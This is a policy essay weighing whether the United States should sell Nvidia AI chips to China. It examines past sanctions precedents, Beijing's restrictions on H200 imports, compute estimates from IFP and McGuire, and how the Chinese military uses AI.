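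China eventually replaced American processors in its fastest supercomputer. In June 2026 LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen that uses Chinese-designed processors, ranked first in the world at 2,198 petaflops. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives its power draw as 42 megawatts, against 30 for the American runner-up. LineShine came only fourth in a test using the less precise arithmetic that AI relies on, which IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) attributes to its lack of accelerators. Success with general-purpose processors is therefore weak evidence of whether China can match Nvidia.

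### ZTE, the best precedent for engagement

ZTE, a Shenzhen company that makes phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 to breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It paid $892 million, and the Commerce Department agreed to suspend a ban on American sales to the company as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then told officials that it had disciplined the employees responsible or was about to, but it had paid them bonuses instead. The department imposed the ban on 15 April 2018.

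ZTE's fibre-optic networks needed American components, and its phones ran on American chips and Google's Android (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018). On 9 May, 24 days after the ban began, the company announced that its main operations had stopped.

In return for lifting the ban, Washington got ZTE to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its entire board and senior leadership, and accept a compliance team that the US Department of Commerce would choose and that would answer to it for ten years, according to the department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The department could also reimpose the ban at any point in those ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said in remarks quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

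The precedent is narrow, though. ZTE had to obey a settlement it had already signed, and the published terms required nothing of Beijing. Washington also did not hold out for the best terms it could get. On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because "Too many jobs in China lost." American law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this, according to Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm. ZTE's dependence gave Washington power over the company, but it also gave Xi a reason to ask for a favour, which Trump granted.

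The ban also strengthened the case in China for replacing American parts. In August 2018 Ding Wenwu, head of the state's main semiconductor fund, called for heavy investment in advanced chips and said the affair had taught ordinary people what chips were, the South China Morning Post reported. Xi renewed his call for "core technologies". The ban added urgency to an existing policy, since Xi had already urged companies in 2016 to make more chips (Fortune, 2018).

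### Huawei's phones

After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company could no longer install Google's apps, including Gmail, Google Maps and the app store, on new phones. It had to use the free, open-source version of Android. Losing the apps hurt Huawei mostly abroad, because Google's services don't operate in mainland China. In 2020 Washington barred chipmakers that use American equipment from making Huawei's designs without a licence, which hurt the company in China as well as abroad. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

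Huawei replaced the software in stages. It announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and sold the first phones running it in mid-2021, according to PhoneArena's *Number of users solidifies Huawei's HarmonyOS as a legitimate iOS and Android*. Those early versions used Android's open-source code so that they could run Android apps. Huawei dropped that code in late 2024, more than five years after the ban. In November 2026 it said more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running versions without Android code, according to the state-owned Global Times' *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100 million devices* (2026).

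The processor took three years, until August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a main chip made by SMIC. SMIC has improved since then but has not caught up. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a newer Huawei phone processor that packs its transistors more densely but is still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

Huawei's own operating system, HarmonyOS, was good enough for the Chinese market but not for markets abroad. Huawei rose from sixth place in the Chinese phone market in 2023 to first in 2025, according to figures in Global Times' *Domestic brands gain ground as China's smartphone market shows resilient, diversified growth* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 24% of the Chinese market but only about 5% of the world market, according to Counterpoint Research figures in VietNamNet's *Huawei đạt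 cột mốc lịch sử* (2026). Android still had 58% in China because Washington had left most other Chinese phone makers alone and they kept using it.

Washington did real damage to Huawei's phone business but did not change the company's conduct. While Huawei was developing replacements for its suppliers' products, it had no offer like the one that saved ZTE. Because Huawei had no way to win those suppliers back, it had a strong reason to do without them.

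### Five weeks in 2025

The most recent case is the only one here in which China had cut off a supply first. In April 2025, Beijing retaliated against Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and in many electronic and military products. American and Chinese negotiators reached a truce in Geneva in May, but Washington thought Beijing was approving the licences too slowly.

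Washington responded by restricting two products that China found hard to replace, chip-design software and jet engines. On 29 May the Commerce Department told Synopsys, one of the largest suppliers of chip-design software, that it needed permission to sell to China. Cadence and Siemens faced the same restriction. Engineers use these programs to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip, and Chinese designers depend heavily on them, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). At about the same time, Washington suspended GE's licences to supply engines for the C919 and C909, two airliners built by the state-owned manufacturer COMAC. The suspension also covered parts from Honeywell and RTX, The Air Current reported.

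On 2 July Washington lifted the software restrictions after China pledged to approve rare-earth licences for American buyers (Reuters, *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths*, 2025). GE confirmed five days later that engine deliveries had resumed.

In this case Washington gained leverage over Beijing itself, which it did not do in any of the other cases. But it won only a promise to restore a supply that American companies had received until April, and in return it restored supplies of its own. The promise also settled little. In October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software before the two sides agreed to another truce.

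Neither ban lasted long enough to test how quickly China could find substitutes. Engines look especially hard to replace. GE Aerospace (2026) still describes its engine as the only one that powers the C909, ten years after the aircraft entered service. But analysts cited in AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale Of Airliner Engines To China* expected the engine ban to speed up Chinese engine development.

### China's leverage over the United States

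Beijing's position in rare earths is stronger than Nvidia's in AI chips. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), and it makes an even larger share of the magnets. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, at 99%. Factories use these materials up, so a carmaker without a licence has to stop production when its stocks run out, whereas AI chips keep working after supplies are cut off.

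Beijing has used this position to retaliate against chip controls. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban and the rare-earth controls of 2025 gave China bargaining power, and The Business Times credits its mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war. But Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips after the truce of late 2025.

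Under that truce, Beijing suspended the ban and the October rare-earth rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only into January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements and the prohibition on exports to the US military are still in force. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures over the November rule on renting chips abroad.

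China can lose its leverage too. American officials are urging other countries to find new suppliers, and each suspension gives companies time to build up stocks. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, Washington has to expect retaliation whenever it cuts off something China needs.

### How far AI chips resemble these cases

Huawei's loss of TSMC is the closest precedent for the hardware. SMIC makes both Huawei's phone processors and its AI chips, and it took three years to produce a worse but usable phone processor. An inefficient processor shortens a phone's battery life, which many buyers will accept. In a data centre, inefficient processors mean using more chips and more electricity for the same work, so the difference matters more while chips are scarce. HarmonyOS is a rough precedent for replacing CUDA. It suggests that a determined company with a large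 home market can build a rival software platform in about five years, but that foreigners may still not want it.

The ZTE case is a poor guide to AI chips. ZTE stopped work within a month because every phone it built needed new American parts, and it gave in because the terms were better than closing down. It could also expect supplies to resume if it complied. A licence for H200s could in theory work the same way, but Washington's reversals over the H20 had little to do with buyers' behaviour, so a Chinese company would reasonably conclude that good conduct does not protect its supply.

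Any leverage Washington gained from chip sales would probably be over individual companies and for modest demands. For example, it might require a cloud company to let inspectors see who uses its last shipment of H200s before it can receive the next. Supporters of engagement usually want more, such as influence over the course of Chinese AI or over Beijing's foreign policy. Washington gained no such influence in any of these cases, even when it withheld jet engines, which China finds harder to replace than AI chips.

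## Will Beijing let Chinese firms depend on Nvidia?

In those earlier cases, Washington cut off American products that Chinese buyers wanted. With AI chips, much of the obstruction since the summer of 2025 has come from Beijing. Each time Nvidia has had a data-centre chip it could legally sell in China, the Chinese government has told companies to buy little or none of it. Developers cannot come to depend on chips that Chinese customs officers turn away, so engagement needs Beijing's consent as well as Washington's.

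### From the H20 to the H200

Within weeks of Washington allowing H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip, especially for government or national security work. They suspected it had hidden features, such as tracking, and asked Nvidia to explain how it worked, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials also asked state-owned and private firms to justify buying Nvidia hardware instead of a Chinese alternative. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reported that Nvidia had hoped for $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 sales in one quarter. But Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on the chip.

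In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, went further and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Beijing now believed Chinese processors were at least as good as the downgraded ones Nvidia could offer. Customs teams then began inspecting shipments at major ports, first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D and later for all advanced chips, including smuggled ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

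The H200 was a much better offer, but China responded in much the same way. In January 2026 customs blocked the chip, and officials summoned technology companies and warned them to buy it only when strictly necessary. According to Mediafax's *China a blocat cipurile Nvidia H200*, which draws on Reuters, Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China, and its suppliers stopped making parts. Asia Times reported that Nvidia moved some of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to newer chips.

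In March Jensen Huang said, prematurely, that Chinese orders had arrived and both governments had cleared the sales. When President Trump left Beijing in mid-May, none of the ten Chinese companies that Washington had approved had received an H200, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). China also blocked one of Nvidia's gaming cards in May.

Beijing relaxed a little in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

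### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Anonymous sources told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months (republished by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). These figures are at least plausible, since Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to American licensing data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

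Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. It did not say how much of this came from the H200 (Financial Express, 2026), though some outlets described it as H200 revenue. The figure cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, about a third of what Nvidia charges for a workstation card. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would cover 80,000 chips, which fits better with deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies.

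On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. Other people have suggested reasons, and the circumstances suggest some more:

- Beijing didn't want the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already largely refused delivery, as The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports.
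- American politics had turned. Washington had announced its rule on renting chips abroad the day before, and Huang had resigned over his affairs five days earlier. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement.
- Nvidia had better uses for its capacity. Kress said that demand for its newest chips was strong enough for the new rule to have no effect on total revenue.

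Beijing's reluctance explains why sales were small, but it doesn't explain well why Nvidia stopped when it did. Its licensed sales in China had finally started to grow, from less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Pressure in Washington seems the likelier trigger, and Nvidia would have lost little by giving in because demand elsewhere was strong.

### What the companies want

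Chinese companies are much keener on Nvidia's chips than their government is. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, the workstation card mentioned above, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The cards cost about $11,400 each, and American rules allow Nvidia to sell them to China. Orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million, twice the number Nvidia reportedly thought it could make for the whole world in 2027.

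Those orders probably overstate demand. Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which gave buyers a good reason to inflate their orders. Prices are better evidence, since people pay them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, one of Reuters' sources said.

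Chinese companies and their government have different incentives. A company that trains a better model this year on Nvidia chips keeps the whole benefit. If it buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead, it loses months fixing faults in their CANN software, and its competitors also get the improved software. Each company would therefore like the others to switch first. The government cares about the industry as a whole and about what happens if Washington cuts off supply, so it has reason to make companies buy Chinese chips that none of them would choose alone.

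Beijing also has reason not to push Chinese chips too hard, because it wants leading Chinese AI models. The July guidance was a compromise. Companies could have some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, but Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference.

### How Beijing controls purchases

The government has several ways to do this, and it has published little about most of them:

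- **Guidance.** Officials summon companies or send them notices. In January they did not say whether the warning about the H200 was permanent, which left them free to change course without announcing anything.
- **Customs and import approval.** Even a company with an American licence and a paid order needs permission to bring the chips into the mainland. This is the strictest control, since officials can apply it shipment by shipment.
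- **Purchase ratios.** In December 2025 regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Under such a rule every sale by Nvidia would help to bring about a sale by Huawei or its smaller rival Cambricon.
- **State-funded data centres.** Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told these projects to use only Chinese AI chips, and to take foreign ones out of any that were less than 30% complete. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, was already building a large data centre mainly with Chinese processors.
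- **Approved-supplier lists.** Government bodies and state-owned companies buy from official lists of suppliers. The industry ministry added Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips to one of them in late 2025, according to the Financial Times.

The last two cover only state-funded purchases. Private internet companies buy most of the advanced chips, and Beijing relies on guidance and customs controls to influence those purchases.

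Little about Beijing's policy on Nvidia's chips is public, so most accounts of it rest on anonymous sources. The main exception is an August 2026 filing to American regulators in which Nvidia said the Chinese government had "restricted" sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia has an interest in blaming American controls for its losses in China, so its statement that Beijing was also responsible carries some weight.

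### Bargaining or substitution?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire called China's refusal of chips such as the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He argued that China makes so few good AI chips that any American ones would help. Beijing was therefore either refusing the H20 to get something better or unaware of how severe its chip shortage was, and he thought the first far more likely.

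A third possibility is that Beijing knows it is short of chips and accepts the shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. David Sacks took this view within days of the H200 decision. "The Chinese government has figured that out", he said of the plan to take customers from Huawei, in an interview reported in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025). Bloomberg reported the same day that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry.

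If the refusals were a bargaining tactic, we would expect Beijing to have turned down weak chips while it could hope for better ones, then bought in large quantities once Washington improved its offer. If they were part of a policy to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, we would expect Beijing to refuse large volumes however good the chips are. It would make exceptions for work that Chinese chips can't yet do, and reduce those exceptions as Chinese production grows.

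Until December 2025 the two readings were hard to tell apart. Beijing refused the H20, and a few months later Washington offered the H200, which is consistent with a successful negotiating tactic. Days before the H200 decision, Huang told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia* reports that Chinese companies also showed little interest in weaker Nvidia chips at first because they hoped American rules would loosen.

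Events since then fit substitution much better than bargaining. Beijing got a far stronger chip and still kept most of the supply out for eleven months. It could now be holding out for Blackwell, but it would lose a lot of compute by waiting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years. Leaving 600,000 H200s idle in the meantime means giving up 600,000 H100e of compute while it is still useful. The port inspections also fit bargaining poorly. Smuggled chips include better ones than Washington allows, so a government that only wanted better chips would have had little reason to look for them.

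Accounts of the two presidents' talks are weaker evidence of what Beijing will allow. Trump said after his visit in May that Xi had not agreed to H200 purchases because he wanted to develop China's own chipmakers, as Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*. But Xi might also have given that reason if he were holding out for a better offer. China's official account of their November meeting didn't mention chips, though the two sides could easily have discussed them in private.

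Beijing does bargain over American controls in general. It threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad, a rule that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "sets everyone back in China". In *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the decisive question for Beijing was whether Washington would change the restrictions themselves. Beijing can bargain over the controls and still replace American chips with Chinese ones at home. It seems content for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad, as long as Chinese chips fill the data centres at home. The condition that most of the licensed H200s stay outside the mainland is consistent with this.

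So the most likely explanation is that Beijing has settled on replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, with exceptions for training AI models. Only an offer of Blackwell chips would test this properly. If Beijing then allowed in hundreds of thousands of them, McGuire would have been right about its motives.

Beijing's exceptions are nearly the opposite of what the case for engagement needs. Beijing admits American chips for training, where they add most to what Chinese developers can do and take the least business from Huawei. It tries to keep inference, where Huawei's Ascend chips can compete, for Chinese suppliers. Sacks hopes to deprive Huawei of customers, but that depends on the kind of sales Beijing is most determined to prevent. The argument that CUDA keeps Chinese firms tied to Nvidia still stands, because training is the hardest work to move to other chips and even a few H200s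 give a company's best engineers a reason to keep using Nvidia's software.

The RTX PRO 5500 will be the next test of Beijing's policy. Chinese companies want it mainly for inference, and Nvidia can sell it without special approval from Washington. If Beijing lets large numbers in during 2027, Nvidia will compete directly with Huawei for work that Beijing has tried to reserve for domestic chips, and there will be less reason to think Beijing has settled on replacing Nvidia's chips.

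## How does denying chips hold back an AI developer?

Supporters of restriction think Chinese AI lacks compute more than anything else, so they want Chinese developers to have fewer American chips. McGuire, who opposes the H200 sales, argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, and is behind only in chips. If so, a shortage of chips holds back a Chinese developer, which then trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments, serves fewer users, and has fewer AI agents working on its own research.

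### From chips to better AI

The size of a training run depends mainly on arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, that makes:

6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

An Nvidia H200 chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and might manage 40% of that in a long training run with thousands of other chips. At that rate, a large model that takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train needs about 700,000 chip-days, which is ten weeks on 10,000 H200s or nearly a year on 2,000. A developer with 2,000 chips will usually train a smaller model, because the large one would be out of date by the time it was finished. McGuire estimates that the compute in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold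 a year since 2018, so a developer whose chip supply stays flat falls behind quickly.

Developers also need chips for experiments. Before a large training run, researchers test new designs, data and training methods on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. A developer short of chips tests fewer ideas, or tests them on models too small to show whether they will work on a big one. Outsiders can't easily see this loss, but it may matter more than the size of any one model, because a good idea reduces the computing needed for every later run.

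Serving users depends more on memory bandwidth. Processing the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, but the chip then writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters for each. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 100 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model 48 times a second. If it answers 30 users on each pass, it writes 1,440 tokens a second but uses only about 15% of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity. (This ignores the memory traffic for the conversations themselves.) Faster memory would therefore help much more here than a faster processor.

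A shortage of inference compute limits the quality of a model's answers as well as the number of users a developer can serve, because current models answer hard questions better when they can run for longer.

AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Running them is inference, so it relies heavily on memory bandwidth. If agents do a growing share of AI research, a developer that can run more of them may sooner find methods that get more out of the same chips, which could widen its lead further. But agents also need chips for their experiments, and where experiments are the bottleneck, running ten times as many agents will produce less than ten times the progress.

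A limit on arithmetic performance alone, like the one BIS set in 2023, restricts training and experiments much more than serving users or running agents. Nvidia's H20 met that limit because its arithmetic performance is low, but it has a lot of memory bandwidth, which helps with those last two uses. The more progress comes from agents, the more a chip like the H20 is worth to a Chinese developer.

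### Why older chips still matter

An AI developer can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, so the amount of computing it gets for its money matters more than the speed of each chip. Supporters of engagement often say that the United States isn't selling China its latest chips, but that limit holds Chinese developers back less than it may seem to.

The most detailed comparison is in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours restriction. It compares the H200 with the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, in servers of eight chips each. At 8-bit arithmetic a B300 server is 2.25 times as fast, so a Chinese developer would need 2.25 H200 servers to match it. At cloud rental prices those cost 23% more than the one B300 server. The developer also has to connect 2.25 times as many chips and pay for 52%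 more electricity. IFP assumes that servers make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, which gives:

(0.71 × 1.23) + (0.19 × 2.25) + (0.10 × 1.52) ≈ 1.45

IFP estimates the extra cost at around 50%. That is a lot, but a government that cares about AI could cover part of it, and China should have enough electricity.

The H200 looks even better for inference. It offers slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300, and McGuire points out that it has 20% more bandwidth than the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump refused to sell to China.

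Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP divides that by 2 because developers do not yet use 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because the test favours systems that link many chips tightly, and by 2.5 because Blackwell chips cost more. That leaves Blackwell about 1.7 times better per dollar. Dividing by 3.5 is doubtful, since it assumes Chinese buyers could link H200s in larger groups than the eight Nvidia now supports. Experts told IFP that if they can't, the H200 is 2.5 to 5 times worse value for typical work with large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Leading Chinese developers favour such models.

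In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. IFP found that developers had trained leading models on a generation of chips for about four years on average. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so developers may not train leading models on the H200 for that long.

### How much compute would H200 sales add?

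IFP estimated how far H200 sales would reduce the American lead in AI compute produced in 2026, using most of the method from its earlier study, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). That study projected that American companies would produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. If the United States keeps three-quarters of the American output and its partners get the rest, it has 31 times as much new compute as China.

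The H200 study gives a range of 21 to 49 times for the same case, with no sales and no smuggling. The lower figure assumes that developers stay with 8-bit arithmetic, and the higher one that they make full use of 4-bit wherever their chips allow it. A B300 performs three times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit, but with larger rounding errors. Hopper and Ascend chips can't compute in 4-bit at all. IFP assumes that about 70% of American compute can use 4-bit. Tripling that 70% multiplies the American total by 2.4, which raises 21 to roughly 50.

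IFP then worked through nine scenarios, which differ in how much China buys and whether chipmakers can expand production to meet the extra demand. If they can't, making H200s for China leaves fewer chips for other customers, because H200s use the same kind of memory and packaging as Blackwell chips. The world's total compute would also be lower, since a silicon wafer yields more compute when it is made into Blackwells. IFP assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on Blackwells and get 70% as much compute. It added up to $15 billion in subsidies and some smuggled Blackwells to that baseline.

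| Case for 2026 | US lead with 8-bit arithmetic | US lead with 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, low Chinese demand | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, high Chinese demand | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

IFP's summary gives a single range for the American lead under unrestricted sales, 6.7 to 1.2 times. This range runs from the best 4-bit case to the worst 8-bit case, though the body of the study lists the latter as 1.3. The body also labels both of its ranges as 4-bit, which must be a mistake. 4-bit arithmetic helps American developers far more than Chinese ones, so the smaller leads must be the 8-bit ones.

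One way to interpret the ratios is as the time a leading developer's training runs take to grow by the same factor, since a 21-fold lead in compute does not make American models 21 times better. At McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year, a factor of 21 takes about two years, a factor of 4 about one year, and a factor of 1.3 about two months. The real gap between models should be shorter, because Chinese developers can copy published methods and concentrate their chips in a few places.

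McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Even by his high estimate, Huawei would make two million AI chips that year, each with at most 80% of an H200's processing performance. Together they would match at most 1.6 million H200s. With Nvidia's chips, China would add more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the H200s equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each centre would be nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in operation.

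Three million chips was a high number. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for Nvidia's sales, they would cost $90 billion, well above Huang's estimate of $50 billion for the whole Chinese market.

Both studies assumed that China would buy what Washington offered, and IFP noted that Beijing had placed no restrictions on chips as good as the H200. But in 2026 Beijing kept most H200s out. Nvidia's revenue suggests sales of roughly 80,000 in its best quarter, about 3% of McGuire's figure, not counting the chips held in Hong Kong. Washington also capped H200 exports, so sales would have been limited even if Beijing had allowed them.

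The assumption of no smuggling did not hold either. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged the smuggling to senators on 3 December. Even limited smuggling changes the ratio a great deal. IFP calculated in its earlier study that smuggling 4% of American output would cut the lead from 31 times to between 11 and 12, because those chips would provide more compute than China's entire production. The ratios also leave out American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

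Neither study describes what happened in 2026, but they are still useful as estimates of what engagement would do if both governments allowed it on a large scale. Their main conclusion, that a few hundred thousand good chips are a large addition for a country that makes as little compute as China does, is hard to avoid.

### Military use

American chips help the Chinese military because military units and research institutes obtain the chips themselves and also use commercial Chinese models trained on American chips.

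There is plenty of evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants the chips. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found that over 540 name specific accelerators (*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces 374 companies involved in the trade, including shell companies and state-owned enterprises.

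The quantities are much less clear. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, and that buyers used their academic status to obscure military and intelligence ties. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, says billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China. He says military AI research organisations are among the recipients, but not how much went to them. Reuters found PLA tenders and patents that mention Nvidia chips, but could not tell whether the buyers had stockpiled them before the controls. Nvidia replied that it can't track individual resales, and described the trade as small quantities of old, second-hand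 products.

Many military uses of AI need very little compute. In 2025 engineers at Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, published models that classify terrain and detect objects and changes in satellite images. Chang Guang has told investors that its AI helps to build a global database of military targets. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers used 16 Nvidia A800s for 150 days. Those chips have about the same total arithmetic speed as five H100s, so a single server with eight H200s could have done the work in a little over three months.

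The company also sold a satellite to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which reportedly used it to gather intelligence for strikes on American bases in March 2026. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* repeats a CNBC report that links this satellite to AI trained on Nvidia chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI. CGEarthEye is not software that runs on a satellite. Chang Guang may also have bought the chips legally, since Nvidia could sell A800s to commercial customers in China for part of 2022 and 2023.

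No export control will reliably keep 16 chips from a determined buyer, and Chinese chips could do much of this work anyway. Restriction has a better chance of affecting the large commercial models that the PLA has started to use. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cybersecurity training system that had to work with DeepSeek and include functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

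A ban on chip sales to military buyers does not stop the People's Liberation Army (PLA) from using DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek publishes them and anyone can download them. Washington would have to deny computing power to the developers themselves. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that relaxing the export controls would help the PLA develop and use AI for command, surveillance and targeting.

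In July 2025, Huang argued that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips and that China already had plenty of computing capacity in supercomputers its own engineers had built, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*. The procurement records contradict his account of what military buyers do. Being cut off from American chips is also less risky than it sounds, because a model trained on Nvidia chips can run on others. The military might well keep American chips out of its missiles and still want them for training the models that select targets.

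### Does China need the largest models?

Restricting chip sales would achieve less if Chinese AI did not depend much on having the most compute. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in testimony to the House Select Committee in April that it does not. He said Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In his account, they therefore put more weight on things other than compute.

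The first is efficiency. Chinese developers have made heavy use of mixture-of-experts models, found more efficient ways for a model to keep track of long texts, and compressed models by storing their parameters in fewer bits. They have also trained their models on the outputs of better American ones, a method called distillation. The second is adoption. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen. The third is robotics, where China can draw on its supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric cars. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

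Of these, efficiency is the weakest argument against restriction. A method that halves the cost of running a model helps a company with a million chips more than one with 50,000, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too. American companies also work on compressing models, as Chan himself says. Distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can help a developer follow closely but not get ahead.

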